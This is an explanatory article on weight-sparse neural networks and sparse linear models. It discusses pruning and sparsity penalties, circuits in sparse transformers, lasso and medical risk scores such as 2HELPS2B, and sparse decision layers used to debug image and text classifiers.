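# Weight sparsity, modularity and the interpretability of sparse neural networks

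## What sparsity, modularity and interpretability mean

A neural network is weight-sparse when most of the connections between its units have a strength of exactly zero. Ordinary networks are dense, meaning nearly every possible connection is in use, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers first wanted sparse networks because they use less storage and energy. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally and why they produce their outputs, want them because a person might be able to trace all of a unit's connections if it has only a few. It is much less clear whether sparse networks also divide into separate parts, and how much ability a network loses by having fewer connections.

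### Weights, activations and two kinds of sparsity

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

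The weights between two layers fit in a matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per input. Here are two possible layers of four neurons, without biases:

```
   A: weight-sparse          B: dense

   0   2   0   0             1  -2   1  -1
   2   0   0  -1            -1   1   2   1
   0   0   0   3             2  -1  -3   1
   0   0   1   0            -2   1  -1   1
```

Layer A has 5 nonzero weights out of 16. Given the input (1, 1, 1, 1), its activations are 2, 1, 3 and 1, so every neuron is active. Layer B has no zero weights, but the same input gives the sums −1, 3, −1 and −1, so only the second neuron is active after ReLU. This is activation sparsity, which depends on the input. Given (1, 0, 0, 0), layer B's first and third neurons are active instead. The zero weights in layer A are the same for every input.

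Two numbers describe how sparse a matrix is. L0 is the count of nonzero weights (5 for A, 16 for B), and L1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values (9 for A, 22 for B).

Activation sparsity can be extreme. In the language models of *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), trained with an L1 penalty, fewer than 30 activations are nonzero on average across the layers, though the number varies considerably with the layer and the input. ReLU naturally produces exact zeros, but many modern language models use smoother functions. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that methods relying on exact zeros do not directly apply to these models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class mixture-of-experts models, which send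 each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks, as weight-dense, because almost all their weights are nonzero even though most are unused on any one input.

### How weights come to be zero

The oldest approach is to train a dense network and then prune it, which means removing weights. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes magnitude pruning, which uses a weight's size as a proxy for its importance and removes the smallest weights. Pruning usually happens in rounds, with retraining in between so that the network can recover. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so eight rounds left 16.8% of the original weights.

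*On Model Compression for Neural Networks* (2023) frames pruning as finding the matrix with a given L0 that is closest to the original. The squared distance between the two matrices is the sum of the squares of the removed weights, so removing the smallest weights changes the matrix least. But it may not change the network's behavior least, because a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is almost always zero.

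The alternative is to add a penalty during training. The L1 penalty adds the sum of absolute weights, times some strength λ, to the quantity that training minimizes. Suppose a single weight *w* has an error of ½(*w* − 3)², so its best value without a penalty is 3. With λ set to 0.5, the best value becomes 2.5, and a weight that would have settled at 0.4 goes to exactly zero. L1 therefore produces zeros but also shrinks the weights that survive. An L0 penalty, as *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) explains, adds the same amount for every nonzero weight, whatever its size. At the same strength, the 3 stays at 3 and the 0.4 still becomes zero. But the count of nonzero weights jumps from 0 to 1 with no slope in between for training to follow, so an L0 penalty needs some smooth stand-in.

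Gao and colleagues set the fraction of nonzero weights directly instead of using a penalty. After every training step, they zero all but the largest entries in magnitude of each weight matrix, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. They start with a dense network and reduce this fraction gradually, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it grows large enough to displace another.

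Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand, and most of their models are 2,048 channels wide. At that ratio, a full 2,048 by 2,048 matrix goes from 4.2 million weights to about 4,200, and a neuron with 2,048 possible inputs would have about two. But they also avoid cutting any neuron below four nonzero values, to keep neurons from going dead. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, gives a rougher figure of a few dozen connections per neuron, compared with thousands in a dense network.

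### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most recent work on weight sparsity uses it. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. This list is the residual stream, and each entry in it is a channel. The stream starts out as a set of numbers standing for the token itself. Every layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update (leaving out a rescaling step) as

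*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

so the stream at any depth is the starting numbers plus everything the layers so far have added.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices, giving a query, a key and a value. The product of one position's query and another position's key determines how much the first position draws on the second. The softmax function turns these products into shares that add up to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions and writes the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and contains ordinary neurons. One matrix reads from the stream into the neurons, and another writes their activations back. A weight-sparse transformer has zeros in all of these matrices. The model computes the attention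 shares afresh for each input, so they are not weights.

The model is trained to predict the next token. Its loss on one prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 if *p* is 0.9. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text, and researchers usually use it to measure capability when they compare sparse models with dense ones.

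### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "inside a quoted string". It may correspond to one neuron or to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons. Barez and colleagues also require that raising or lowering the feature change the behavior tied to that property.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to name.

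Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by letting features share neurons. It is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also appear when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A circuit is the set of units (nodes) and connections (edges) that carries out one behavior. Researchers differ on what counts as a node. Some count a whole attention head as one, while Gao and colleagues count single neurons and channels, so a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes three nodes and two edges. Because of this difference, circuit sizes from different papers often can't be compared.

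Ablation means switching a unit or weight off, by setting it to zero or freezing it at its average, to see what changes. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablate one weight at a time. They run a model twice over the same text, once with the weight at zero, and compare the predictions at every token. One weight in a small model trained on simple stories mattered mostly around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted". To test a circuit, researchers can ablate everything outside it and check that the behavior survives, then ablate the circuit itself and check that the behavior breaks. Both tests give evidence about the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the full model in what it does and how it does it.

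### Structural and functional modules

"Module" has two meanings in this literature, and switching between them causes confusion. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) defines a structural module as a set of neurons with strong connections among themselves and weak connections to the rest. Researchers can look for such groups in the weights without running the network, and score the division with a measure such as the normalized cut. A network's clusterability is how well its weights divide in this way. A functional module is a part that serves one function, and finding one requires observing what the network does.

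A clean division in a network's wiring doesn't guarantee a division of labor, and one small network on an artificial task is enough to show this. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied a network made of two groups of 25 neurons. Each group saw its own handwritten digit, and the task needed roughly one bit of communication between the groups, namely whether the other digit was odd or even. The experimenters controlled *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present. A standard score of structural modularity, *Q*, is then (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*), which reaches 0.5 when the groups are fully separate. With a tenth of the 625 possible connections in place, *Q* is already 0.41. Yet the groups were still only weakly specialized at values of *Q* above 0.4, and specialization rose sharply only close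 to the maximum.

A network can also have separable functions that ablating individual neurons does not reveal. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) used a test from neuroscience called double dissociation. Two functions are doubly dissociated if damage to one part of the system harms the first function and spares the second, and damage to another part does the reverse. They applied the test to recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, trained on eleven cognitive tasks. For one pair of unrelated tasks, in a type of network that earlier work had judged non-modular, ablating the neurons most associated with each task gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Ablating directions in the space of activations, each a mixture of many neurons, gave 0.47.

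### What counts as interpretable

No single test establishes whether a network is interpretable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that the word covers several distinct ideas. One is simulatability, meaning that a person could take the input and the weights and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, meaning that each part has its own intuitive meaning. Lipton adds that a linear model with enough terms can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so the type of model is a poor guide to its transparency.

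In practice, researchers measure interpretability indirectly. The easiest way is to count parts, such as the edges in the smallest circuit that still performs a task. Gao and colleagues use this count as their main measure and concede that it is "only a proxy for interpretability".

Another stand-in for interpretability is the share of units that someone can label. Frankle and Bau use network dissection, which compares the image regions where a unit is highly active with regions that people marked as showing, say, a texture or an object. The unit counts as interpretable if the overlap between the two exceeds 5% of their combined area. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do something similar for single weights. A language model writes a short rule for when the weight matters, and the weight gets credit only if the rule also works on text that wasn't used to write it.

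The remaining measures need human subjects. They include how well people can predict a model's output and how well they notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that making a model's output easier to predict does not necessarily make its mistakes easier to notice. In experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were the best at predicting its output. But when the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom, participants who could see the coefficients corrected the error less than those who could not.

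The likely cause was information overload. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd apartment nearly eliminated the difference, and people who had to write down their own estimate before seeing the model were also better at correcting it. Showing a model's workings therefore doesn't always hurt, but a model can pass the prediction test and still leave its users worse at catching its mistakes.

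Automatic interpretability scores also have limitations. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) reports that pruned image networks with 0.1% accuracy still did well on a score meant to measure how well an observer could understand their decisions.

### Why fewer connections might help, or not

Sparsity is meant to make a network easier to interpret by leaving fewer connections to read. A person can describe a neuron with two inputs, but usually not one with 2,048. Gao and colleagues also argue that if each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, training has less opportunity to spread one concept across many of them.

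It is equally reasonable to expect sparsity to make a network harder to interpret. A network pruned from 4.2 million weights to 4,200 may need to use each remaining weight for several functions at once. The zeroed weights need no explanation, but all the network's complexity is in the ones that remain. In 2019, Frankle and Bau suggested that pruning might either remove clutter that hides a simpler function or force the network into compressed representations that obscure the concepts a person would recognize. They also considered that pruning might not affect interpretability until it starts to reduce accuracy.

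Differences in capability make it harder to decide between these. OpenAI found that, at a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made its models easier to interpret but less capable. A weaker model may be easier to interpret simply because it does less, so sparse models need to be compared with dense models that perform equally well.

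## Sparse linear models and scoring systems

The belief that a model with few terms is easy to understand comes from statistics. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. If most of the coefficients are zero, it is the simplest kind of weight-sparse model. People have long worked with such models by hand. In 1928, for example, Burgess published a score for predicting parole violations.

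### The lasso

In the early 1990s statisticians had two standard ways to simplify or stabilize a linear model. Subset selection keeps some inputs and drops the others, but a small change in the data can lead to a very different selection. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients. It is more stable, but it keeps every input. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a method meant to combine the advantages of both. The lasso picks the coefficients β that minimize

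Σᵢ (yᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)², subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ *t*

where yᵢ is the outcome for case *i*, xᵢⱼ is that case's value for input *j*, and α is a constant. A smaller *t* forces the coefficients closer to zero. Capping the sum of absolute values in this way is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty to the error.

An L1 penalty can set a coefficient to exactly zero because its pull toward zero stays equally strong as the coefficient shrinks, whereas the pull of a squared penalty fades. Suppose the error for a single coefficient β is ½(β − 0.4)², which is smallest at β = 0.4. With an L1 penalty of 0.5 × |β|, the slope of the total is β + 0.1 for positive β, which is always positive, and β − 0.9 for negative β, which is always negative. The minimum is therefore at exactly zero. With a squared penalty of 0.5 × β², the slope is (β − 0.4) + β, so the minimum is at β = 0.2. Making the squared penalty ten times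 stronger only brings β down to about 0.036.

Tibshirani tried the lasso on data from men about to have prostate surgery, using eight clinical measures to predict their level of prostate-specific antigen. The lasso kept the same three measures as subset selection: cancer volume, prostate weight, and whether the cancer had reached the seminal vesicles.

Tibshirani writes in his summary that the lasso sets some coefficients to "exactly 0 and hence gives interpretable models". He assumes that zero coefficients make a model interpretable. His simulations measured prediction error and counted zeros, but did not test whether people understood the smaller models better.

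### Scoring systems

Doctors wanted few terms because they did the arithmetic at the bedside. CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A total of 3 means a stroke risk of 5.9%. A panel of experts agreed on the points. Other scores use rounded coefficients from an ordinary statistical model fitted to data.

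Rounding can do a lot of damage, because a coefficient below 0.5 becomes zero even if it matters. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, search for the best whole-number coefficients directly. Their method, SLIM, minimizes

(share of cases misclassified) + *C*₀ × L0 + ε × L1

with every coefficient limited to a small range such as −10 to 10. *C*₀ is the most accuracy that the method will give up to remove one input. If it is 0.01, an input has to improve accuracy on the training data by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The L1 term is too small to affect accuracy or sparsity. It only breaks ties, so that the method prefers *x*₁ + *x*₂ to 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, which makes the same predictions.

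*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes RiskSLIM, a successor to SLIM that predicts a probability instead of a yes or no. The user adds up the points and a fixed constant to get a score *s*, and the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). RiskSLIM keeps SLIM's L0 penalty but replaces the count of mistakes with the logistic loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

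Finding the best such score is hard because 20 inputs, with 11 allowed values for each, give about 7 × 10²⁰ candidates. RiskSLIM can avoid checking them all because the loss is bowl-shaped, so a plane that touches it at one point never rises above it. Several such planes together give a lower bound on the loss, and RiskSLIM discards any region of candidates where this bound is higher than the loss of the best score found so far. If it runs to the end, it proves that no better score exists under the same limits. On one artificial problem with 50,000 cases and 20 inputs, a standard version of this approach was still far from the best answer after six hours. RiskSLIM found a good score in 9 minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

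Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with several rounding methods on six public datasets, allowing at most five inputs and 20 minutes of computing. They measured calibration (how closely predicted risks match observed rates) and AUC (the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one). RiskSLIM had the best average calibration on five datasets and the best or joint-best AUC on five. On data about telemarketing calls, plain rounding reduced every coefficient to zero, so the model gave every customer the same risk of 11.9%. RiskSLIM proved its answer optimal within the time limit on only two of the six datasets.

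### One patient's seizure risk

Many seizures have no outward signs, so hospitals may monitor critically ill patients with continuous electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings. The monitoring is expensive, so doctors need to know who is likely to have a seizure. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM on 5,427 recordings from three US hospitals to build a risk score called 2HELPS2B, which they limited to six variables.

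A hypothetical patient had a seizure last year. The patient's EEG shows discharges on one side of the brain that repeat 1.5 times a second, as well as some isolated spikes.

| Finding | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| Periodic discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
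| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 0 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

The published risks fit the RiskSLIM formula with a constant of −3, so this patient's 3 points give *s* = 3 − 3 = 0 and a risk of 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. If the discharges came 2.5 times a second instead, the total would be 4 points and the risk 73%. A doctor can see which finding raised the risk, and can disregard it if the recording was poor.

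The score also performed well on 2,111 new patients at six centers (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020, *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*).

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Observed, original data | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Observed, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

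They recommend at least 24 hours of monitoring for a score of 2 or more, 12 hours for a score of 1, and a one-hour screening for a score of 0. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the score on routine recordings, most of which lasted 20 to 30 minutes. Seizures followed within a day in none of the cases with a score of 0, 12% of those with a score of 1, and all five with a score of 4 or more. Five cases are too few to say much about high scores.

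2HELPS2B performed slightly worse than a larger model that Struck and colleagues fitted with no size limit and no rounding. The larger model used 21 variables and reached an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.819 for the six-variable score. Its average calibration error was 2.0%, compared with 2.7% for 2HELPS2B.

### Simple models and obscure inputs

Rudin (2019) generalizes from results like these in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which argues against the usual practice of attaching a separate, simpler explanation to a complex model. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the complex model everywhere, nobody would need the complex model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which case is theirs. Rudin also denies that simple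 models must be much less accurate, at least on tabular data whose columns are already meaningful. The seizure score is fairly good evidence for this, though there was some gap in accuracy.

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that a person can make sense of a linear model part by part only if the inputs make sense, which rules out anonymous or heavily engineered ones. Even a familiar input can mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) likewise separates features that a person can read and understand from features that are only ready for a model to use. One of its examples is an engineered feature that predicts well but is called "x12".

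The 2HELPS2B formula is short partly because experts had already done the difficult work of defining and recognizing its inputs. Anyone can add up the points, but the people who entered the EEG findings had to complete a training module and pass an examination on recognizing the patterns. Struck and colleagues had also merged several patterns with similar risks into single items, and tested different frequency cutoffs before settling on 2 per second.

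This objection applies even more strongly to neural networks. The inputs to a neuron deep inside a network are the activations of other neurons, which nobody has named in advance. A neuron with two inputs is easy to describe only if someone already knows what those inputs represent.

### What people do with a small model

The apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested directly whether fewer terms help. The first one had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the model's predictions were the same whether it had two inputs or eight and whether its coefficients were visible or hidden. The two-input formula was

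price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

The small visible model was easier to predict but had almost no other benefit. On ordinary apartments, people followed it no more closely than the large hidden one. The model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to copy it. People did do better on these apartments with a model than without one. A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US median gave similar results.

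The number of inputs also had no strong effect on whether people caught the model's mistakes. Only seeing the formula did, and it made people worse at catching them. For the overpriced three-bathroom apartment, which had 726 square feet, the formula gives $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 is for the bathrooms. People who had this arithmetic on their screens corrected the price less than people who did not.

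There is some evidence that if a model's coefficients are shown, it is better to have few of them. People who saw all eight coefficients of the large model were the worst at predicting the model's output, strayed furthest from it on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not plan this comparison, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

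The participants were members of the public pricing a series of apartments, and experts with more time may behave differently. The researchers themselves are an example, since they found the flaw with the bathrooms by reading the coefficients and then designed the odd apartments to exploit it. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. One anecdote is not enough to establish the point, but a sparse model may well be more useful to someone auditing it than to someone relying on it for the next decision.

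### Different data, different variables

When inputs are correlated, it is also often unsafe to conclude that the variables on a model's short list are the ones that matter. Suppose two inputs are nearly identical and their coefficients need to add up to 2. The L1 penalty is the same whether the coefficients are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1, so small variations in the data can determine which input stays. The squared penalty is 4 for the first split (2² + 0²) and only 2 for the second (1² + 1²), so ridge regression spreads the weight across both inputs. *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* lists highly correlated inputs among the situations where the lasso may do badly, and the elastic net combines the two penalties partly for this reason. Whole-number scores have the same problem. Ustun and Rudin report that redundant inputs produce several optimal scores.

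Tibshirani's early results already showed that the lasso does not reliably select the right inputs. In one simulation, three of eight inputs truly affected the outcome, neighboring inputs had a correlation of 0.5, and each dataset had 20 cases. The lasso selected exactly the right three in only 2.5% of datasets. It kept all three in 95.5%, but usually with others. Subset selection was exactly right more often, in 24% of datasets, but it missed at least one of the three in almost half. In the prostate data, two of the three selected measures had coefficients that stayed clearly away from zero when Tibshirani resampled the data, but the coefficient for the third, prostate weight, did not.

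In a larger demonstration, *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (Mullainathan and Spiess, 2017) divided data on American homes into ten parts and fitted a lasso to each to predict house values. The selected variables differed from part to part, but accuracy stayed about the same. Someone who saw only one of the ten models could easily have concluded that a variable missing from it had nothing to do with house prices.

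There may also be no short list of important predictors. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) analyzed datasets from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance with a method that could favor either few predictors or many. The data usually supported a wide range of models, often with many predictors, rather than a single sparse one. When many predictors matter, requiring sparsity also reduces accuracy. In another of Tibshirani's simulations, all eight inputs had the same modest effect, and the median error was 2.30 for ridge regression and 4.87 for the best version of the lasso.

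Many different models can be about equally good, which Rudin and colleagues see as an advantage. They call the collection of such models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2022), they argue that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model, and that experts can then pick a model that fits what they know. RiskSLIM already allows some of this. For example, a hospital can require any score that uses the patient's sex to also take account of high blood pressure. When the algorithm proves its answer optimal, the hospital can also see how much that requirement worsens performance on the training data.

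This answer is a good one for someone who needs a usable rule, since a doctor does not need 2HELPS2B to be the only accurate seizure score. But it doesn't justify inferring that the omitted variables are unimportant. Explaining a particular neural network is likewise different from explaining the data it learned from. A second sparse network trained on a different sample might keep entirely different connections, but a correct account of the first network's connections would still be correct.

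## A sparse decision layer on top of a deep network

Most image and text classifiers end in a linear model. The layers below turn the input into a list of numbers, and the last layer, called the decision layer, computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) made the decision layer sparse and left the layers below it unchanged. Later researchers adopted the approach, and several use the same software.

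The numbers that reach the decision layer are called deep features. Each is the activation of one unit and does not necessarily represent a single property of the input. ResNet-50, the image network in these experiments, has 2,048 deep features. ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the decision layer has about two million weights, far too many for a person to read.

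### Refitting the last layer

Wong and colleagues discard the original decision layer, run the training data through the rest of the network, and fit a new linear model to the deep features. They use the elastic net, which for a single numerical output minimizes

(1/2*N*) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ [α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ²]

where *N* is the number of examples and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature *j* for example *i*, rescaled so that all features have the same average and spread. For classification, a loss suited to classes replaces the squared error. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mix of the L1 penalty and the squared one, which keeps correlated features together. In their timing tests α was 0.99, so the penalty was almost entirely L1.

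One value of λ gives one model, so they fit a hundred. The first λ is just large enough to set every weight to zero. They then lower it in equal proportions to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. Suppose three uncorrelated features would have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 without a penalty. If α is 1, each weight is its unpenalized value minus λ, or zero if that would be negative:

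| λ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

This is the path from a dense model to one whose weights are all zero, read from bottom to top. Their software computes it for all of ImageNet in about six hours on one graphics card.

They pick a point on the path by setting aside a tenth of the training data and taking the sparsest model whose accuracy on this held-out data is within 5% of the best. The threshold is a judgment call, and they say other applications may need a different one.

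On ImageNet, cutting the number of features per class from 2,048 to about 20 lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. With a sparse decision layer on BERT, a 2018 language model with 768 deep features, accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative fell from 91.5% to 90.4%, and the five features with the largest weights were enough to reach 90.4%. The drop was larger for a classifier of ten kinds of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%, and for one detector of threatening comments, from 77.5% to 69.0%. A detector of insults improved from 72.7% to 77.1%.

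Keeping the dense layer and reading only its largest weights reveals almost nothing about how the model decides on the sentiment task. The dense layer is right 53.1% of the time when it uses only its top five features, barely better than chance, and 91.3% of the time when it uses everything except those five.

### Three experiments with annotators

Wong and colleagues then used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people benefit. Five people saw each task, and the answer was a majority vote weighted by their confidence.

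In the first experiment, people had to predict the model's output. For each of 100 classes, they saw five features drawn at random from those with substantial weight in the decision layer. Each feature was shown with its weight and a synthetic image that strongly activates it. People then chose which of three photographs best matched the features, without being told the class. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. People were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, while guessing would give 33.3%. Even when the right photograph showed an object from a different class, they did better with the sparse layer (57.3% against 30.6%), so they weren't just recognizing the class.

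There are two reasons for caution. First, the experiment compared samples of features rather than complete explanations. Five features were a fair sample of the sparse layer, which used about 39 per class here, but a tiny sample of the dense layer's 2,048. That difference is arguably the point of a sparse layer, since nobody would look through 2,048 features. Second, the network was adversarially trained, meaning that its training included images altered to fool it. Such networks have more recognizable features but are less accurate, and this one was right only 57.7% of the time with the sparse layer.

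The second experiment used a standard network to look for spurious correlations, meaning cues from an object's surroundings. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of classes that share a feature, such as xylophones and ice lollies, and showed people the three images from each class that most activate the feature. The participants said whether all six images had a pattern in common, described it, and judged whether it belonged to each object or to its surroundings. With the sparse layer, they identified a pattern in 20% more cases, and a smaller fraction of the patterns they found were spurious.

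Some of these patterns drove the predictions. When the researchers edited water into photographs of other things, the sparse model classified the photographs as "snorkel", and when they added a chain-link fence, it classified them as "ballplayer".

The third experiment examined misclassified images. For each one, the researchers found the feature that most favored the wrong class over the right one, by multiplying each feature's activation by the difference between its weights for the two classes. Setting this one feature to zero corrected 5,673 errors, or 26%, in the adversarially trained network. (The paper's main text gives over 30%.) The researchers then showed people some of these images with pictures of two features, one behind the wrong answer and one behind the right answer, but no class names. People said that the feature behind the wrong answer matched the image in 70.7% of cases,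 and that it was the better match in 60.1%. When a random feature took its place, the figures were 16.6% and 10.6%. So for many of these errors, people could also see in the image the pattern that contributed to the error.

### A bias that changed direction

The best debugging example involves two BERT models that label online comments as toxic or not. Other researchers had found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. The second, Debiased-BERT, was meant to fix this.

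Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to Debiased-BERT and examined the few features behind each label. They used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, to estimate how much each word contributes to a feature. They averaged each word's contribution over all the sentences containing it and put the 30 strongest words in a word cloud. Identity words had largely gone from the features for "toxic" but made up 43% of the words for "non-toxic". The model had learned to associate identity words with harmless comments.

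They checked this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model had labeled correctly. This changed the label to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% of the time in the original dense model, even though the dense model's own decision layer had shown much less sign of the problem. Some of these comments may have been close to the cutoff of 0.5 already, because the three examples in the paper start with toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52. Still, the sparse layer revealed a fault in the dense model that it was fitted to.

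### Five features per class

Twenty features are still a lot to keep in mind, but the elastic net does poorly with fewer. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) limited it to five features per class, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 58.0%. The network had learned its features for a dense layer, and five of them don't carry enough information.

The remedy is to fix the sparse connections and then retrain the network below so that its features adapt to them. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) kept 97% to 100% of the dense model's accuracy this way on four image datasets. QPM improves the choice of connections. It picks 50 of the 2,048 features and gives each class five of them, all with a weight of 1. It makes these choices with an optimization program that rewards features that correlate with their classes, penalizes near-duplicates, and forbids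 any two classes from having the same five. After retraining, accuracy on ImageNet is 74.2%. A successor, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), also requires many similar classes to share four of their five features, and reaches 75.3%.

The limit of 50 features in total matters as much as the limit of five per class. With 1,000 classes, each feature has to serve 100 of them on average, so it can't simply detect one class. Without a limit on the total, a low number of features per class can be meaningless. On a newer version of ResNet-50, an elastic net with only 1.1 features per class gets 66% on ImageNet, because the features are already close to being class detectors. Saying that the model labels a photograph "goldfish" because its goldfish unit is active explains very little.

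Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, freeze the main network and train a small adapter between it and the sparse layer. Their method beat a dense linear layer on the same network, by 88.3% to 87.9% on bird species and 94.0% to 91.7% on car models. The dense layer may be a weak baseline, since it scored lower than the network's developers had reported with a richer set of inputs.

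Retraining also means that the five features describe the new network, so they may not reveal a fault in the dense one it came from, whereas the sparse layer did reveal a fault in Debiased-BERT.

### Concepts with names

A concept bottleneck model is also meant to provide names for the features. One layer predicts concepts such as "antenna" or "control knobs", and a linear layer then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Many of these models used hundreds of concepts per decision. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced comparisons at a fixed number of effective concepts, defined as the average number of nonzero weights per class. Five became the usual cap because a person can easily inspect that many. To reach the cap, the method adjusts λ in the software of Wong and colleagues.

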